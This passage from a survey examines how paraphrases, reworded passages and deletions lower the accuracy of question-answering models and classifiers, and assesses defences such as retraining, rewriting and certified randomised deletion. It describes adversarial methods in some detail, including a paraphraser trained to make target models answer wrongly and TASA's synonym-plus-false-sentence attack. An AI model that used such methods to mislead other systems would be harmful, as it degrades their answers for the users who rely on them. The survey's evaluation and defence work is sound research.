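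The effect is still small, and Blohm and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which represent words of similar meaning in similar ways. The test was also easy, because every replacement word had a pretrained vector and all except "buddy" had appeared in the training data. They also wrote the rules without checking which ones fooled the models. Ribeiro and colleagues chose replacement rules that fooled a model, and those rules flipped a larger share of answers.

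### Ordinary paraphrases and misleading ones

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, built two test sets that show how much a question's wording matters. Both reword SQuAD questions and leave the passages unchanged.

For the first set, Gan and Ng trained a network to rewrite a question using a suggested word or phrase taken from a large database of paraphrases. Two crowd workers judged each of 3,000 rewritten questions, and Gan and Ng kept a question only if both workers agreed that it had the same meaning as the original. They used at most one version of each original, which left 1,062 questions chosen without using the target models.

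These ordinary paraphrases could still cause errors. One passage contains the words "the growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe flattened". A model correctly answered "flattened" when asked what "was happening to" subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe, but answered "growth" when asked what "was going on with" them.

Gan and Ng wrote the 56 questions in the second set by hand. They looked in the passage for a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, such as another year, and reworded the question with words that appear near the wrong answer. One passage says that *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for high-definition television (HDTV) starting with a 2009 special. The model answered 2009 to the original question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", but 1963 to the new version, "Since what year has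 Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The words "in HDTV" still rule out 1963, so a careful reader would give the same answer to both questions.

The table gives F1 scores for the original questions in each set and for their paraphrases.

| Model | Ordinary set, original | Ordinary set, reworded | Misleading set, original | Misleading set, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
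| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

Ordinary paraphrases lowered F1 by 2 to 3 points, and misleading ones by 26 to 43. For the misleading set, Gan and Ng used only passages that contained a suitable wrong answer with usable words nearby, so the larger drop isn't a failure rate for SQuAD as a whole. The set has only 56 questions, so BERT's 25-point fall in exact match is a net loss of 14 answers. Gan and Ng describe an independent check of the ordinary paraphrases but not of these 56.

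Like Jia and Liang's added sentences, the misleading set exploits models' reliance on matching words, but its misleading words are in the question rather than the passage.

Gan and Ng also retrained the models to see whether more varied questions would help. They made one version of each model for each test set, adding 25,000 automatically paraphrased training questions to each version. They drew suggestions from the paraphrase database again for the ordinary set, but for the misleading set they drew them from sentences in the passage that contained a name or date of the same type as the answer.

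| Model | Ordinary set, F1 before → after | Share of loss recovered | Misleading set, F1 before → after | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.63 → 88.62 | 31% | 63.18 → 73.85 | 41% |
| DrQA | 74.25 → 75.00 | 38% | 48.94 → 49.86 | 3% |
| BiDAF | 73.51 → 75.94 | 73% | 38.30 → 47.49 | 21% |

Retraining helped every model, even though nobody checked the new training questions and some had changed meaning. But BERT remained more than 15 points below its original score on the misleading set. Retraining also lowered F1 on the full set of original questions, by 0.1 to 0.5 points in the first case and 0.5 to 1.3 in the second. In *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022), a different training method raised BERT's F1 by 1.0 point on the ordinary set and 4.2 on the misleading one.

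### The same accuracy from different answers

Average accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers, because paraphrases sometimes turn wrong answers into right ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports both directions of change. On one set of questions, GPT-4o answered 79.2% of the originals correctly. It then got 6.1% of the paraphrases wrong when it had been right on the original, and 23.3% right when it had been wrong. If every question has equally many paraphrases, 100 questions divide like this:

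| | Right on the paraphrase | Wrong on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Wrong on the original | 4.8 | 16.0 |

The model's accuracy is 79.2% on both wordings, yet almost one answer in ten changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Comparing average scores would miss these changes, which matter to a user who asks a question only once. On two other datasets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, paraphrasing lowered the average accuracy of four OpenAI models by only 0.5 to 2.6 points.

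In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy and consistency of 34 language models on paraphrased questions. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of 52,935 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, without changing the answer options or their order. On average, a model gave the same answer to the original question and all five paraphrases for about 70–85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. For the rest, it gave at least two different answers, so at least one was wrong.

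Most models also scored higher on the original wording. On MMLU, a benchmark with questions from 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better on the originals than on the paraphrases, five did about as well, and one did worse. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark, so someone using these benchmarks only to choose the better of two models would usually make the same choice with either wording.

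The size of the fall in accuracy is less clear. Lunardi and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.54 on both the first and fifth paraphrases. The average on the originals is 0.59 if each benchmark counts equally and 0.55 if each question does, so accuracy fell by either about 5 points or less than 1, depending on which way they averaged. Even a small fall could produce the MMLU result, since a test with thousands of questions can detect small differences.

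Highly consistent models aren't always accurate. Consistency correlated negatively with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51), but positively among larger models (0.79). Four of the weakest models have identical scores on all six benchmarks, each close to the 25% expected by chance. They would get such scores if they always picked the same option, which would also make them perfectly consistent.

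Lunardi and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning five times and chose the final answer by vote. For models that could do this reliably, the average gain in accuracy was usually below 3%, and consistency dropped by about 7%.

The quality of the paraphrases is the weakest part of this study. Nobody checked them by hand, and Lunardi and colleagues say further validation is needed. Models gave more distinct answers as more paraphrases were added, and the researchers took this as a sign that the paraphrases were varied but faithful. But adding answers can never reduce the number of distinct ones, so faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern.

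The prompts raise two more doubts. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", but the task in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, is to choose which of four endings best continues an unfinished text. A paraphrase that supplied its own ending could contradict the right option. The published prompt for the target models has a place for the question and options but not for a passage, and the questions in the RACE benchmark are about passages. If the models didn't see the passages, their low consistency on RACE may reflect guessing.

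### How many wordings does the model get?

Some researchers report worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every wording of it correctly. *The Wording Effect* (2026) applies this measure to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original wordings and 38.2% in the worst case. It scored 99.2% in the best case, where answering one wording of a problem correctly is enough. Across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between worst-case and best-case accuracy averaged 74.7 percentage points.

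The gap between average and worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the number of wordings per question. Suppose a model has an independent 95% probability of answering each wording correctly. With five wordings, it gets all of them right for 77% of questions, and with 20 wordings, for only 36%. Its average accuracy is 95% in both cases. A real model's answers to different wordings of the same question aren't independent, so its worst-case accuracy falls more slowly, but it still falls as the number of wordings grows.

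Faulty paraphrases also affect worst-case scores more than average scores. If 1% of paraphrases change the right answer, a test with one paraphrase per question has 1% faulty questions. With 20 paraphrases per question, 18% of questions have at least one faulty version, and a model that answers that version correctly will probably be marked wrong. Paraphrase checking that is accurate enough for average scores can therefore be too inaccurate for worst-case scores.

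### Memorised questions and unfamiliar wording

Language models may have been trained on benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorised an item could be less accurate on a paraphrase because the text no longer matches what it memorised. It could also be less accurate because the new wording is less clear, leaves out a detail or leads to the wrong answer.

If the original wording were just one of many equally good ones, paraphrasing would help about as often as it hurts, and average accuracy would stay the same. GPT-4o's results above follow that pattern. A consistent fall in accuracy suggests that the original wording has some advantage. The model may have memorised it, but the original may also be clearer, since people who knew the intended answers wrote the benchmark questions and a paraphrasing program may make them less clear.

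Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models were less accurate on paraphrased questions. The questions came from the easy and Challenge (harder) parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased.

| Model answering | Questions | Original accuracy | Accuracy on paraphrases | Reported fall |
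|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 300 easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 299 harder | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 300 easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 299 harder | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

A fall of 0.06 on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 right answers. Navarro Carranza suggests memorisation as a possible cause but didn't check whether the questions were in the models' training data. His automatic checks ensured that each paraphrase was long enough and differed from the original, but not that it kept the meaning. In some that he inspected by hand, the paraphraser had added or left out information. The size of the fall therefore depends on both the model that wrote the paraphrases and the model that answered them.

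Lunardi and colleagues looked for memorisation by comparing older benchmarks, which have had more time to enter training data, with newer ones. More models did better on the original wording than on paraphrases in the older benchmarks, as expected if they had memorised the questions. But the correlation across the six benchmarks was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on three forms of each question. Their average accuracy was 0.615 on the originals, 0.564 on paraphrases and 0.545 on versions that referred to things indirectly. This decline is consistent with memorisation, but an indirect reference can also make a question harder for someone who has never seen it. The drop varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest accuracy on the originals at 0.833, lost 14.6 points on the indirect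 versions, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher on them than on the originals.

Gan and Ng's results show that paraphrasing can lower a model's score even when the model has not memorised the test items. They trained their models on one part of SQuAD and tested them on another, and F1 still fell by 2 to 3 points on checked paraphrases. A fall of this size is therefore weak evidence that a language model has memorised the test. A better test would apply the same paraphrasing method to questions written after the model's training ended. If accuracy fell as far on those questions, memorisation would not be needed to explain the fall.

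### A paraphraser trained to find failures

Most of these tests use paraphrases written without regard to the target's mistakes. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, instead trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write paraphrases that cause wrong answers to factual questions. The training has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for paraphrases that keep the meaning and differ from one another.
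2. It earns a further reward when a paraphrase makes a target model answer wrongly a question that it had answered correctly before.

In both stages, a paraphrase gets no reward if a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that its meaning has changed. This is stricter than TPRL, which only lowers the reward for such a paraphrase. However, the rule depends on how accurately DeepSeek-V3 detects changes in meaning, and training can also lead the paraphraser to produce the changes it misses.

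During training, the target was another copy of Qwen2.5-3B. Yu and colleagues then tested the paraphrases on other models, using only the questions that each model had answered correctly before paraphrasing. The table gives the share of those questions for which a single paraphrase, or at least one of five, passed the meaning check and caused an error.

| Target model | SimpleQuestions, one / five | PopQA, one / five | TruthfulQA, one / five |
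|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% / 86.7% | 37.6% / 82.2% | 48.0% / 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% / 51.4% | 46.3% / 60.8% | 41.7% / 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |

GPT-5 made far fewer errors than the other models, but five attempts still found a failure for roughly one question in seven on TruthfulQA and one in four on SimpleQuestions. These rates exclude questions that a model first got wrong and then got right, so they can't be subtracted from its original accuracy. The weaker models also answered few questions correctly originally. Qwen2.5-3B got only 21% of the SimpleQuestions items right, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses that a new wording would easily change.

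The instructions also ask for awkward questions, suggesting double negatives, nested clauses, unusual word order and archaic language, so the results reflect difficult wordings more than typical ones. Training helped less than the main results suggest. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B as the target, DeepSeek-V3 received the same instructions but not the training, and its single paraphrases caused errors on 50.8% of questions, compared with 45.5% for the trained model. With five attempts, the two were almost equal, at 84.5% and 85.8%. The trained model's advantage is its much smaller size.

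Yu and colleagues had at least three graduate students judge each of 500 paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions. By majority vote, the students found that 83% of single paraphrases kept the meaning, while DeepSeek-V3 had accepted 87.5% over the whole dataset. These figures are close, but the 4.5-point gap matters because GPT-5's error rate on that dataset is only 6.2%. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepts 4.5 of every 100 paraphrases, and GPT-5 answers those as they are worded, they could account for most of its errors. The true share is uncertain, because some paraphrases that change the meaning still have the same answer and the two percentages come from different numbers of questions. Checking GPT-5's errors directly would show how many come from such paraphrases.

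Yu and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on their paraphrases paired with the right answers. They then tested it on eight new paraphrases of each SimpleQuestions item, keeping those that passed the meaning check. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model became more consistent but did not seem to learn many new facts. They report no comparison with a model trained only on the original questions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on that dataset.

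GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, are the strongest models in these 2026 papers, so newer models may do better. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested both on six multiple-choice benchmarks with several kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typos and changes to spacing. Depending on the kind of edit, average scores fell by 0.4% to 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 0.8% to 9.3% for GPT-5. The 9.3% figure has a 95% confidence interval from 4.1% to 17.2%, so these results only roughly show how sensitive the models are. The ranges also cover edits other than paraphrases, so the effect of paraphrasing alone could be near either end.

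### Rewording the passage around the answer

Passages are harder to paraphrase safely than questions, because a passage contains many facts and the question may depend on any of them. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, avoided much of this risk because they did not change any sentence that contained the answer. They used a paraphrasing program to reword the other sentences in passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA, then tested BERT and a version of BiDAF. The paraphrases had no statistically significant effect.

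Wu and colleagues also asked people to compare a sample of 100 edited SQuAD passages with the originals. Paraphrasing preserved the meaning in 83% of cases, compared with 65% for replacing a quarter of the words with similar ones. Some paraphrased passages therefore lost part of their meaning, but that part may have been irrelevant to the question.

*TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain why paraphrasing affected the models so little. When the researchers removed everything except the sentence containing the answer, BERT's F1 on SQuAD rose by 2.9 points, from 88.2. On balance, the other sentences lowered the score, so rewording them should have little effect. Questions that require facts from several sentences would be a harder test.

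Wu and colleagues then designed a stronger attack, which they call strategic paraphrasing. They ranked the words of the passage by a kind of leave-one-out score, then had the paraphrasing program reword the passage without using the five most important words. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55.

In their printed example, the question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", and the answer is Demaryius Thomas. The original passage says that Thomas led the team with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards and six touchdowns, and that Emmanuel Sanders caught 76 passes. In the paraphrase, Thomas "was leading a team of 1,304 yards and six touchdowns", while Sanders still caught 76 passes. The model changed its answer from Thomas to Sanders.

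The paraphrase omits the 105 receptions, so it no longer states the answer to the question. A reader could still rule out Sanders, since he caught 76 passes, and might choose Thomas because the text describes him as leading. But a reader who required the text to state the answer would decline to give one. The model's answer is wrong in either case, but the example tests the effect of missing evidence more than the effect of new wording. The edit also changed "receiver" to "earman", which is not a football term.

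The method makes this kind of loss likely because numbers and names, unlike common verbs, often have no synonyms, so a program forbidden to use them can do little except leave them out. Wu and colleagues note that many of the forbidden words also appear in the question. At least in the printed example, this attack also changed the sentence containing the answer, which their ordinary paraphrases never did. The 83% for ordinary paraphrases is therefore weak evidence of how often strategic ones kept the meaning, and Wu and colleagues report no separate check. The fall of 5.4 points includes both errors caused by new wording and errors caused by missing facts.

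A reader could catch such losses by trying to answer each question from the reworded passage alone. A reader who instead judged whether the whole passage means the same would reject some harmless edits and could miss the loss of a single number.

### Rewording the answer sentence

Cao and colleagues attacked the answer sentence itself. They first tested which of its words BERT relied on. Removing the nouns, verbs and other content words that the sentence shared with the question, apart from names, lowered F1 by 16.7 points. Keeping only those words and the answer lowered it by just 1.8 points. When these kept words were put in random order, the best result was 2.9 points above the original score. BERT could therefore often find the answer by matching words, even when the sentence made no sense.

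Their attack, TASA, uses this weakness twice:

1. It replaces words in the answer sentence that also appear in the question with synonyms, such as "looked into" for "investigated". The answer itself stays the same.
2. It adds a second sentence at the end of the passage, which keeps the matching words but changes the names and gives a false answer.

Only the first step is a paraphrase. The second is a new version of Jia and Liang's attack, so the combined result overstates what rewording can do. Cao and colleagues ran each step separately against BERT on SQuAD:

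| Edit to the passage | F1 | Edited passages produced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.23 | (10,570 originals) |
| Answer sentence reworded | 67.68 | 5,646 |
| False sentence added | 70.91 | 8,709 |
| Both | 50.87 | 9,559 |

Rewording seems to do slightly more damage than adding a false sentence, but the rows cover different questions. The rewording step alone produced usable passages for only about half of the dataset, perhaps because many answer sentences share few replaceable words with the question. If BERT kept its average score on the questions each attack left out, F1 over the full dataset would be about 77 with rewording and 74 with the false sentence. By that estimate, the false sentence does more damage overall, and rewording does more only where it is possible. The estimate is rough because the questions an attack can edit may be easier or harder than the rest.

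Unlike strategic paraphrasing, TASA keeps a reworded passage only if another model, trained on answerable and unanswerable questions, judges that it still answers the question. TASA then discards passages with low scores for similarity and fluency. Cao and colleagues also had people check samples of the finished passages, which mostly contained both edits. The right answer was unchanged in 79.1% of the samples, with a margin of error of 4.7 points.

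Bad synonyms can't explain all of the remaining 21%. Raters accepted only 85.9% of passages from T3, an attack that adds a sentence and leaves the original text intact. They rejected the other 14% or so even though the answer sentence was unchanged, either because they made mistakes or because the added sentence made the answer unclear. The extra 7 points for TASA may come from rewording, though the margins of error overlap. Cao and colleagues don't report a separate check of the reworded passages, so the F1 of 67.68 can't be reliably corrected for faulty paraphrases.

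### Edits by Wikipedia's own editors

All the passage edits described so far come from programs written to test or fool a model. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used changes that Wikipedia editors had already made. Since SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, they could search each article's history and replace a passage with its next version. They kept a question only if all its reference answers still appeared in the new text.

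The changes had little effect on BERT and 15 related models. Relative to the original scores, F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. The largest fall on answerable questions alone was 3.1%. Nobody had chosen these edits to cause errors, so the small falls better reflect ordinary use than the results of TASA or strategic paraphrasing do.

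They then compared cases where at least one model became wrong after an edit with cases where every model stayed right. The purpose of the edit made little difference. Style corrections and added detail caused errors about as often as they left answers unchanged, and vandalism sometimes helped a model find the right answer. The position of the edit mattered much more. Among answerable questions, the answer sentence had changed in 65.5% of the cases with errors but only 28.5% of the cases without.

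This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which rewording the answer sentence had a large effect and rewording the rest of the passage had no significant effect. But some of the errors may not have been failures to recognise a paraphrase, because Wikipedia editors also add, remove and correct facts. The answer must still appear somewhere in the edited text, but the text may no longer support it. For example, if an editor removed the clause about Sam's wedding but the passage still mentioned the Shire, the question would remain in the test with its old answer.

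Larger language models, including some released years after BERT, also made errors on these edits. Part of the evidence comes from two sets of questions that the researchers assembled from the smaller models' errors. These results show that different models share some weaknesses, but the sets are harder than a random sample of Wikipedia edits would be.

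## Defences against paraphrase and deletion

A defence should make a model's output change less often when the text is paraphrased, or when sentences are deleted but the remaining text still supports the answer. When a deletion removes the evidence for the answer, the defence should make the model decline to answer. Most of the methods below are designed only to make the output change less often.

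### Retraining on attacked texts

The simplest defence is to attack a model, add the attacked texts to its training data with their original labels, and retrain it. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, a later version of their paper on greedy search. They used their joint attack on sentences and words to alter a random 20% of each training set.

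| Model and task | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy under attack | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, news | 93.3% → 94.5% | 16.5% → 32.7% | 21% |
| LSTM, spam | 99.7% → 99.5% | 31.1% → 50.1% | 28% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 96.4% → 97.3% | 30.0% → 46.7% | 25% |
| Convolutional, news | 93.1% → 93.8% | 35.4% → 40.0% | 8% |
| Convolutional, spam | 99.1% → 99.2% | 48.6% → 54.2% | 11% |
| Convolutional, Yelp | 93.6% → 94.9% | 23.1% → 44.4% | 30% |

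Retraining improved every model's performance under attack and hardly changed accuracy on the original texts. But the attack still succeeded on 45% to 65% of the texts that the retrained models classified correctly before the attack.

Lei and colleagues tested the retrained models against only one attack, and they don't say whether they ran it again or reused the texts that had fooled the old models. Reusing old texts can make a defence look much more effective than it is. Suppose an attacker has 15 paraphrases of each text, and each paraphrase has an independent 10% chance of fooling the classifier. At least one will work for 79% of texts. If retraining halves the chance to 5%, a test that reuses the old successful paraphrases will find that 95% of them now fail, but an attacker who tries all 15 again will still find one that works for 54% of texts.

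In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) retrained BERT classifiers on attacked texts as a baseline for their own method. They then attacked the retrained classifiers afresh on four datasets, with no limit on queries, using five methods that change words or characters. In these 20 tests, retraining never raised the share of failed attacks by more than 2.7 points. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, it lowered that share by about 8 points for two of the methods. The models and attacks differed from those of Lei and colleagues, and researchers may put less effort into a baseline than into their own method. Still, the results give little reason to expect retraining to keep working against an attacker who adapts.

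Kassem and Saad trained a paraphraser, TPRL, to attack classifiers, then retrained five classifiers with its output added to the training data. Accuracy on TPRL's attacked texts rose by an average of 7.7 points. For the smaller version of BERT, it rose from 34.8% to 42.3%. Accuracy on original texts rose in 19 of 23 combinations of classifier and dataset. These changes were small, from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.8, but Kassem and Saad also added little data. For example, they added an average of 359 sentences to the 6,920 in SST-2.

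They also retrained the classifiers on texts from StyleAdv, an attack that rewrites a sentence in a different style. Accuracy on StyleAdv's attacked texts rose by an average of 21 points, almost three times the gain for TPRL, but this result is suspect because many of the training texts may have been mislabelled. Three annotators per text judged whether sampled SST-2 paraphrases kept the original sentiment. By majority vote, only 10 of 31 from StyleAdv did, compared with 26 of 36 from TPRL. Each paraphrase was given its original's label, so if the training texts had similar error rates, the classifiers learned to label many negative reviews positive and many positive ones negative, and the test counted the same mistakes as correct.

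Accuracy on ordinary reviews supports this explanation. Retraining on StyleAdv's texts lowered it by 1 to 3 points for four of the five classifiers, but RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 49.9%, about what guessing would give. Even retraining on TPRL's texts may have introduced some errors, since about a quarter of the sampled texts had changed sentiment.

Kassem and Saad seem to have tested each retrained classifier only against the attack that supplied its training data. They also tested whether texts written to attack one classifier could help train another, but measured only accuracy on original texts. BERT-large reached 93.2% on SST-2 after training on texts aimed at a smaller RoBERTa model, and 92.6% after training on texts aimed at BERT-large itself. Attacked texts can therefore be useful extra training data for other models, but these results do not show whether they help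 those models resist a new attack.

### Training for agreement across paraphrases

Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer to every wording of a question. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) did this for multiple-choice questions without passages, drawn from four benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question once, so each question had three wordings, including the original.

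Choi then looked for questions on which wording mattered. Llama 3.1 8B answered each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi kept a question if the model was right in all eight orders for only one or two of its three wordings. This left 10,274 of 31,610 questions.

The filter makes faulty paraphrases more common in the dataset, because a paraphrase that changes the right answer will often make the model seem inconsistent, and the question will then pass. If 3% of the original questions had a faulty paraphrase and all of those passed, they would make up 9% of the final dataset. Choi infers that the paraphrases are good because the model's average accuracy is similar on the three wordings, but this similarity can't rule out errors on this scale.

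To measure consistency, Choi takes a model's accuracy on each of a question's three wordings and computes their standard deviation, SD. The score, XParaCon, is

XParaCon = −log₂(average SD over all questions).

A higher score means more consistent accuracy, and each extra point halves the average SD. For example, if a model answers two wordings of a question correctly in every option order and the third correctly in a quarter of them, the accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.25. Their SD is 0.354, and the score for that question alone is 1.5.

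Choi fine-tuned three small models to restate a question, write a paraphrase, check that the question and paraphrase have the same correct option, and then answer. The table converts the XParaCon scores back to average standard deviations, so lower values mean greater consistency.

| Model | Knowledge, accuracy | Knowledge, average SD | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, average SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
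| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.220 → 0.162 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.158 → 0.138 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.139 → 0.132 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.045 → 0.035 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. Llama improved the most, but Choi had chosen the questions because Llama answered them inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would therefore make it look more consistent, just as people picked for one unusually bad test score tend to do better on the next test. The smaller gains for the other two models are better evidence.

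The fine-tuned models were also tested with a different prompt from the originals, one that instructed them to write a paraphrase before answering. The original models weren't tested on that prompt, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from training. On general knowledge, the fine-tuned Llama 8B closed only 43% of the gap in XParaCon to the 70-billion-parameter version, although Choi describes the fine-tuned models as comparable to much larger ones.

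Llama's results on mathematics show that a model can become more consistent and less accurate at the same time. The right answer to "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" is £8. A model that answers £24 to every wording has accuracies of 0, 0 and 0, so its SD is zero and it counts as perfectly consistent. Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B got less than half as many mathematics questions right as Llama 8B, but its average SD was much lower.

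Correct answers in the training data should discourage a model from settling on a wrong one, but they don't guarantee higher accuracy, as Llama shows.

### Rewriting and voting before classification

A defender can also change the text before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. Gupta and colleagues trained ATINTER, a rewriter based on the language model T5, to undo attacks. They attacked the training texts with TextFooler and kept every intermediate version, since each change TextFooler makes lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label. ATINTER learned to restore the original text from each of these versions and to leave unedited texts as they were.

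The table gives the share of attack attempts that failed, averaged over the five attacks, for an ordinary BERT classifier, the retrained baseline, and BERT with ATINTER in front of it.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, BERT → with ATINTER | Attacks failed, BERT | Attacks failed, retrained | Attacks failed, with ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.4% → 92.0% | 20.4% | 17.3% | 29.4% |
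| MR (sentiment) | 84.2% → 84.3% | 25.5% | 23.8% | 32.9% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 83.5% → 83.0% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| AG News (topics) | 94.9% → 94.7% | 46.6% | 47.1% | 67.6% |

If these figures exclude texts that BERT misclassified before any attack, as is usual, accuracy under attack is a little lower. For SST-2 with ATINTER, it would be about 27% (0.92 × 29.4%).

ATINTER kept almost all the accuracy on unedited texts, and it also worked for classifiers it had not been trained to protect. After training with BERT on SST-2, it raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks against RoBERTa from 5.0% to 25.1%. Using a larger rewriter, a 3-billion-parameter T5, raised the average for SST-2 to 45.9%. However, running the extra model takes time: classifying a text took 95 milliseconds with ATINTER, compared with 22 for a defence that only retrains the classifier.

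None of the five attacks paraphrases whole sentences, so these results don't show that ATINTER would work against SCPN, TPRL or a language model. The BAE results suggest that it might not. BAE uses BERT to find replacement words that fit the context, and ATINTER helped least against it, with gains of 0.2 to 2.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to BAE's different way of choosing words. A fluent paraphrase would differ even more from TextFooler's texts and may contain no odd word for ATINTER to detect. Since ATINTER also learned to leave normal text unchanged, it could leave the paraphrase unchanged too.

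SampleShielder, another defence in the same comparison, classifies several random parts of a text and combines the results. On AG News, it raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks from 18.2% to 52.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 4 points. But clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 76.8% on SST-2, and from 83.5% to 41.4% on MNLI, not far above the 33% expected by chance. Most parts of a news item suggest its topic, but a short review may have only one word of praise, and removing a "not" can change the label of a sentence pair.

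### Guarantees against deletion

Voting over damaged copies can also provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness. In randomised deletion, a program makes many copies of a text and deletes each word with a fixed probability *d*. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the output. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) proved in *RS-Del* how many edits such a system can withstand.

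The proof is short when the attacker can only remove words. Suppose there are two labels and the winning one gets a share μ of the votes. The attacker removes *r* words. With probability *d*ʳ, random deletion would have removed all of those words anyway, and the copies made in those cases are just like copies of the shortened text. The losing label's share of the votes on the shortened text therefore can't be more than (1 − μ) / *d*ʳ. The output can't change while this is below one half, which means

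*r* < log(2(1 − μ)) / log *d*.

If the attacker may also insert or replace words, the bound is tighter:

*r* < log(1.5 − μ) / log *d*.

With 90% of the words deleted from each copy on average, the two formulas give:

| Votes for the winning label | Edits of any kind | Removals only |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 15 |
| 95% | 5 | 21 |
| 99% | 6 | 37 |

Most sentences have more than six words, so the middle column would rarely cover the replacement of a whole sentence. It also wouldn't cover the earlier paraphrase about Sam's wedding, which is at least nine word edits from the original. The last column covers the removal of a 20-word sentence only if about 94% of the copies get the same label, even though each copy keeps only about a tenth of the words. That's plausible for a long review full of complaints, but less so for a text whose label depends on one sentence.

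Huang and colleagues also allow the program to delete larger chunks, which for a text could be whole sentences. The invented review with two complaints about the acting has four sentences. If the program deletes each with probability one half, all 16 possible copies are equally likely. The classifier labels 13 of them negative (the empty copy is a tie and counts as positive), so μ is 0.81. The formula guarantees the label against the removal of any one sentence, but not two. This limit is exact here, because with one acting complaint gone, "negative" still gets five of eight votes, but with both gone, it gets only one of four.

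The system can't try every copy, so it estimates μ from a random sample, and the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. It abstains when the sampled votes are too few or too evenly split to establish a clear majority. It can still be very confident about a text that has lost its evidence.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware, where the elements are bytes. On one dataset, the classifier labelled 91% of files correctly with a guarantee against any 128 byte edits. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reviews, emails and news, with RoBERTa as the classifier. It deletes a larger share of longer texts. Above a minimum rate, it sets the deletion probability to 1 − *k* / length, so that about *k* words remain. With *k* = 20, it would delete 90% of a 200-word review and 95% of a 400-word one.

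AdaptDel and a tuned version of it guaranteed that predictions would not change under over 50% more edits, on average, than earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered text was at most 2% lower. The median number of different texts covered by the guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10 million ways to replace one word in a 200-word text.

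*Text-CRS* (2023) uses a different kind of random noise for each of four basic word edits. Its guarantees concern changes in word order and distances between word vectors. *AdaptDel* says that guarantees of this kind typically don't cover any fixed number of insertions, deletions and replacements. It also acknowledges that counting edits is only a stand-in for checking whether the meaning has stayed the same.

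### Training to abstain

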